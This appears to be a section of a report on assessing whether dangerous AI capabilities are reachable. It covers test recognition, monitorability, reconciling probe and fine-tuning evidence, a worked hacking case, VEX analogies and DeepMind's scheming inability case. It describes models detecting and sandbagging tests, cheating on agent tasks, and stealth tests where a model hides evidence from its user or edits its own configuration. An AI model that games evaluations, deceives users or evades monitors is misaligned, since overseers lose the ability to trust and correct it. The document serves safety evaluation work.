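Better tests alone can't replace monitoring, because models increasingly recognise tests. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). They may then give the answers that evaluators expect. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the risk that they may also sandbag in capability tests. Fine-tuning can counter some of this, but it can't show how the model will behave with real users.

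A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, while giving it a false explanation of the test's purpose made them substantially worse.

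A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits that pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the model, in one line added to a task, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The work took only a couple of days and covered one change to one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

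Williams and colleagues used records of real use to make tests harder to recognise. They took the opening of a real conversation with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in real use. The researchers then predicted how often it would misbehave after release, generally to within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

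The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was far outside that range. The researchers predicted that one form of cheating would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it usually did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

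Even an accurate replay covers only the kinds of conversation that people have already had. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Outside evaluators may not have time for such large studies. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

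AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that caught half the dangerous events with one model will catch half with the next.

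## Reaching a verdict when the evidence conflicts

An assessor may find that a probe detects a skill, prompts fail to bring it out, and a fine-tuned copy of the model performs it well. All three results can be correct, because they concern different kinds of access and different budgets. One confirmed success is enough to show that a capability can be reached, but failures are evidence only that it can't be reached with the amount of effort the assessor put in.

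### One success and many failures

If an actor can reach a capability, anyone with more money or more access can reach it too, since they could do the same thing. A failed search carries over only in the opposite direction:

```
success at budget B:  reachable at B, at larger budgets and for stronger actors
failure at budget B:  evidence about B, smaller budgets and weaker actors only
```

The success has to be competent. The model must have done the task on new problems whose answers weren't in the prompt, and an expert or a reliable automatic check must have confirmed the result. The tester must also have used only the access that the actor has. A success by a version trained not to refuse therefore doesn't show that a chat user of the public version can reach the capability.

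One success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. A single success in 50 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.1%, so if the actor needs a higher rate, the assessor has to measure the model's actual rate.

"Unknown" is the right verdict when the actor has a larger budget than the test used, when scores were still rising when the test stopped, or when the search method failed on a positive control. It is also right when two pieces of evidence conflict and nobody has run the test that would explain why.

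### What to do about each conflict

| Conflict | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the capability, but elicitation fails | The model recognises good answers but can't produce them; the elicitation was weak; the probe learned the task itself or a surface feature | Check the probe against controls, then try worked examples, longer runs and fine-tuning |
| A probe finds nothing, but elicitation succeeds | The model builds the answer over many steps; the probe read the wrong layer or moment; the prompt supplied the answer | Fix the prompt and tools, then repeat on new problems |
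| Both fail, but a little fine-tuning succeeds | The model was refusing, misreading the format or underperforming; the skill was latent; the training taught it | Give the same training to a model that lacks the subject, then put the training examples in the prompt |
| Every test fails, but an incident occurs in use | The people or agents involved had better tools or more time; the model recognised the tests; the product differed from the tested version; the report is wrong | Reconstruct the incident from logs the model can't alter, then repeat it with the same version and tools |

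The second conflict is the easiest to settle. If the model also succeeds on new problems, the capability is reachable even if the probe indicated otherwise, just as a function that runs is reachable even if the call graph shows no path to it.

In the first conflict, the probe's result is a reason to search harder. An assessor who has already tried everything within the actor's budget may still conclude "not reachable at this budget", but should record the probe's result because it suggests that a better method might succeed. In the third conflict, the assessor should not reach a verdict for a chat user before trying prompting again, using what the fine-tuning revealed.

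A confirmed incident overrides the failed tests for anyone with at least the same access and resources as those used in the incident. It also casts doubt on the assessor's other negative results, because if the testing missed one capability due to a poor scaffold, it may have missed others for the same reason.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a company sells access to a model, and an assessor wants to know whether a customer could use it to break into a small business network. The actor is a programmer with no security training who has two weeks, $2,000 and an ordinary paid account that allows automated use. The company's filters are on. The test set contains 40 unpublished practice networks. The skill counts as reachable if the actor, given one of these networks at random, would have at least a 50% chance of breaking in before the money ran out.

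A long run costs $10, and the actor can afford 200 on one target. Doing 200 runs on each of the 40 networks would cost $80,000, so a test that looks expensive can still include too few runs.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Training data | Plenty of public security material, with no filtering |
| Probe for useful next steps | AUC of 0.84, against about 0.5 for the control |
| Public version, $2,000 per network | 1 of 40 networks; most runs end in refusals or blocks |
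| Version trained not to refuse, same budget | 8 of 40 |
| The same version, fine-tuned on 30 published solutions to other exercises | 27 of 40 |
| A similar model with little security training, fine-tuned the same way | 4 of 40 |
| The version trained not to refuse, with the 30 solutions in the prompt and the best of three scaffolds | 11 of 40 |
| Three months of monitoring | No confirmed break-ins; the monitor caught 12 of 20 planted attacks |

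The training data give no reason to think the skill is absent, and the probe suggests the model can distinguish good steps from bad ones. Refusals explain only a small part of the public version's failures, since removing them raises the score from 1 to 8. Fine-tuning on the 30 solutions has a much larger effect. The comparison model gained little from the same solutions, so the fine-tuning probably drew out a skill the first model already had.

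That makes it more likely that some prompt would work, so the assessor returns to prompting and reaches 11 networks, or 27.5%. Because there were few networks, the true rate for this method could be as high as about 41%, which is still below 50%. Raising the spending from $1,000 to $2,000 per network added no successes, and the same prompting methods had brought out the hidden skill in all ten control models. The testers were also more skilled than the actor and faced no filters. The clean monitoring record adds almost no evidence, because the company doesn't know how many customers tried.

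The verdict for this actor is "not reachable at this budget". The 41% accounts for random variation in which networks were chosen, but not for the possibility of a better prompt that nobody has found.

Suppose instead that the same programmer can download the weights. Fine-tuning on the published solutions costs $400, which leaves $1,600 for attempts, and the assessor's 27 successes came from runs that stayed within the total budget. The success rate is 67.5%, and even the lower 95% bound is about 53%. The verdict becomes "reachable", although the model and the budget are the same.

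With the original access but a threshold of 10% instead of 50%, the verdict becomes "unknown". The public version's single success is compatible with a success rate of up to 11%, and the version without refusals does much better than 10%. The verdict therefore depends on whether the programmer could get past the safeguards for less than $2,000, which nobody has tested.

### VEX and the reasons for "not affected"

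Software suppliers have a standard way to publish a verdict and the reason for it. In a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, the supplier lists a product's status for a known flaw as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines five reasons a supplier can give for "not affected".

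CISA wrote the reasons for software. The comparison with AI models in the last two columns is original here and has no official standing.

| Reason | Software example | Closest claim about a model | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component is absent | A product contains no Java, so a flaw in the Java library Log4j can't affect it | The service lacks a tool that the task requires | A customer connects the tool |
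| The vulnerable code is absent | The compiler removed the function | The model never learned the capability, or has lost it | A document in the prompt or a little training supplies it |
| The program never executes the code | An application uses OpenSSL only for random numbers and never runs the code with the Heartbleed bug | No prompt or scaffold within the budget brings the capability out | Somebody tries one that the assessor didn't |
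| An attacker can't control the code | The network ports that an attack needs are off, and users can't turn them on | Only fine-tuning brings the capability out, and this actor can't train the model | The weights leak, or the company starts a fine-tuning service |
| Protections already block the attack | A built-in firewall that users can't change blocks those ports | Refusals and filters stop the actor | The actor gets past them |

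The last reason is much harder to justify for a model than for software. CISA reserves it for protections that attackers can't subvert, that users can't switch off, and that completely prevent exploitation by known methods. Filters that let through even 1% of attempts don't meet this standard.

Documentation for the security tool DevGuard advises suppliers to work down the list because the earlier reasons are stronger and easier to verify. For models, the claims near the top are still the strongest, but some are the hardest to verify. An engineer can check whether a finished program contains a function, but showing that a model never learned something takes training records, a comparison model and a series of attacks. By contrast, anyone can check whether a company offers fine-tuning.

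VEX documents are also only assertions by whoever wrote them, and readers decide whether to believe them. They cover known vulnerabilities one at a time, but attackers often chain several together. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) warns that a product doesn't automatically inherit the status of its components. The same caution applies to a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model, because the developer may have assumed a plain chat window when it judged a capability "not reachable."

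### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One kind, the inability argument, is that a model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. This argument requires a "not reachable" verdict on at least one ability needed to cause the harm.

Google DeepMind published a detailed example about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developer doesn't share. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, so that it can get around oversight. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning it can discover and use facts about itself and its surroundings. By this argument, a model that lacks either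 ability could not cause severe harm through scheming.

Five tests measure stealth. In one, the model works as an email assistant with a secret instruction to make its user miss a meeting and hide the evidence. Eleven tests measure situational awareness. In a typical one, a setting in the model's own configuration file prevents it from finishing a task, and it has to notice this and change the setting without being told. The argument holds if a model passes fewer than four stealth tests or fewer than nine awareness tests.

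The most capable models passed three of the eleven awareness tests and two of the five stealth tests. The paper reports that no model passed any of the other stealth tests, but its results table lists a third as passed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The total is still below the limit if that test is counted.

Each model generally made 50 attempts at a test. When all 50 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.1%. The pass mark for the awareness tests was 20%, so more attempts of the same kind would hardly have changed the result. Elicitation is the greater weakness, because Phuong and colleagues used only prompting, reused their best Gemini prompts for the other companies' models, and took no measures against sandbagging. They also found that telling a model about the relevant configuration settings greatly increased its success. They took this to confirm that the models lacked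 awareness rather than the ability to act on it. But in real use a manual or an earlier message could give a model the same information, so the missing ability may be easier to reach than one would infer from the scores.

Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use. They could not tell whether the tested system was the bare model or included tools and memory. They also asked for a statement of what would invalidate the argument, because it depends on the model lacking some abilities that developers are trying to improve.

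The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. The incident is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but an accident is weaker evidence about what a deliberate saboteur could do. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, cost more than $460 million, which is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

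Barrett and colleagues found it unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives later scores of three out of eleven on awareness tests and one out of four on stealth tests, but states that the company had not yet linked these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

### How safety frameworks treat weak elicitation

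Developers' safety frameworks set capability levels that trigger extra precautions, so a weak test can leave a model without precautions it needs. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company does in testing, and concludes that tests should be conservative. The company aims to test with suitable scaffolds and computing budgets. It also sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

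Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a hacking benchmark and none of 13 in the second. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and kept precautions in place anyway. When the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies the precautions for that level, which is a sensible way to treat an "unknown" verdict. It took those precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in biology and chemistry, and later analysis found that the model had not reached the level.

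A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the capability that testers missed, and the framework doesn't estimate how much that might be. It also doesn't require fine-tuning on the dangerous task, which the EU's Code of Practice lists as one way to avoid under-elicitation. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that all leading companies should do this. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and public reports contained limited evidence that it was doing so. The gpt-oss tests are one published case in which it did.

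Google DeepMind's more recent documents cover the problem at greater length. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on elicitation for hacking and manipulation, and one on deliberate underperformance in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Presence or reachability as a basis for policy

A company or regulator could require precautions whenever a model has a dangerous latent capability, or only when a realistic actor can reach it.

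One argument for acting whenever a dangerous capability is present, even if it seems unreachable, is that it could become reachable overnight, while precautions may take months to build. If someone steals or publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can permanently bypass the safeguards on the company's servers. Even without a leak, prices fall and scaffolds improve, so a skill that costs $50,000 to draw out this year may cost $500 before long. Assessors also have a record of underestimating what models can do. A policy based on presence doesn't require them to predict an attacker's skill, and it also covers agents that misbehave without an attacker.

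Supporters of acting on reachability can answer that judging by presence alone would flag nearly every capable model, much as scanners that only match library versions raise many false alarms. Finding bugs helps people defend software as well as attack it, and a model that knows a lot of biology will know some dangerous biology. If every such model faced the same restrictions, developers would gain nothing from building better safeguards, and regulators would have no way to distinguish a closely monitored service from a model anyone can download.

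*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* supports the second view by separating capability from risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk from four quantities:

```
expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor
                         × chance of success × damage per success
```

Suppose 20 people can get past a service's safeguards, each makes two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If the weights leak and 2,000 people can make attempts at the same rate and with the same success, the expected harm rises to $2 billion a year. The model's capability is the same in both cases, which supports basing policy on whether people can reach it. But a single leak multiplied the harm by 100, which is the best argument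 for taking precautions before anyone can reach the capability.

The two policies are closer than they look. Training can add skills as well as draw out existing ones, so even a rule about whether a capability is present has to specify how much effort counts. In practice, this makes it a rule about what a very strong actor could reach. Which actor a developer should consider depends on whether it can undo its decision. Before publishing weights, or deciding how well to guard them, a developer should consider what a well-funded expert could draw out over the next few years. For a monitored service that it can change or shut down within hours, it can reasonably judge by what customers can reach now, provided it keeps checking.

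Google DeepMind partly follows this approach. Under its framework, it recommends a security level for the weights based on the model's capability, and judges public access by the risk that remains after safeguards. It can also relax both standards if other companies' models are similarly capable and less protected, but that comparison can mislead over a series of releases.

### Events that should reopen a verdict

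A "not reachable" verdict should come with a list of events that would invalidate it. Google DeepMind requires a new capability assessment when a later version of a model is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier justification. A verdict can also become wrong even if the model doesn't change.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Prompting and fine-tuning tests, and any test of a removal claim |
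| The product gains a tool, memory or wider permissions | The analysis of what its tools permit, and tests on whole tasks |
| Somebody publishes a better scaffold, attack or training set | Elicitation with the new method |
| Prices fall, so the actor can afford more than the assessor tested | Longer runs and more attempts |
| The developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them | Every test, for an actor who can train the model |
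| The developer weakens or removes a safeguard | Attacks on the remaining safeguards |
| Investigators confirm misuse, or a model that recognises tests | A reconstruction of the incident, and tests that are harder to recognise |

A removed safeguard is easy to overlook because the people who remove it may not know that a verdict depended on it. DevGuard warns that when a supplier removes a protection, a VEX statement that relied on it silently becomes false. Each verdict should therefore name the safeguards it depends on, and the developer should notify the assessor before changing any of them.

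A verdict also needs a review date, since nobody will notice every new method or price cut. VEX documents show when they were first issued and last updated, and a supplier can renew the second date to confirm that the status still holds. When a new flaw becomes public, CISA recommends that suppliers first list the status as "under investigation" and replace it when they know more. An AI developer could similarly change "not reachable" to "unknown" on the day one of these events occurs, without waiting for the new tests.
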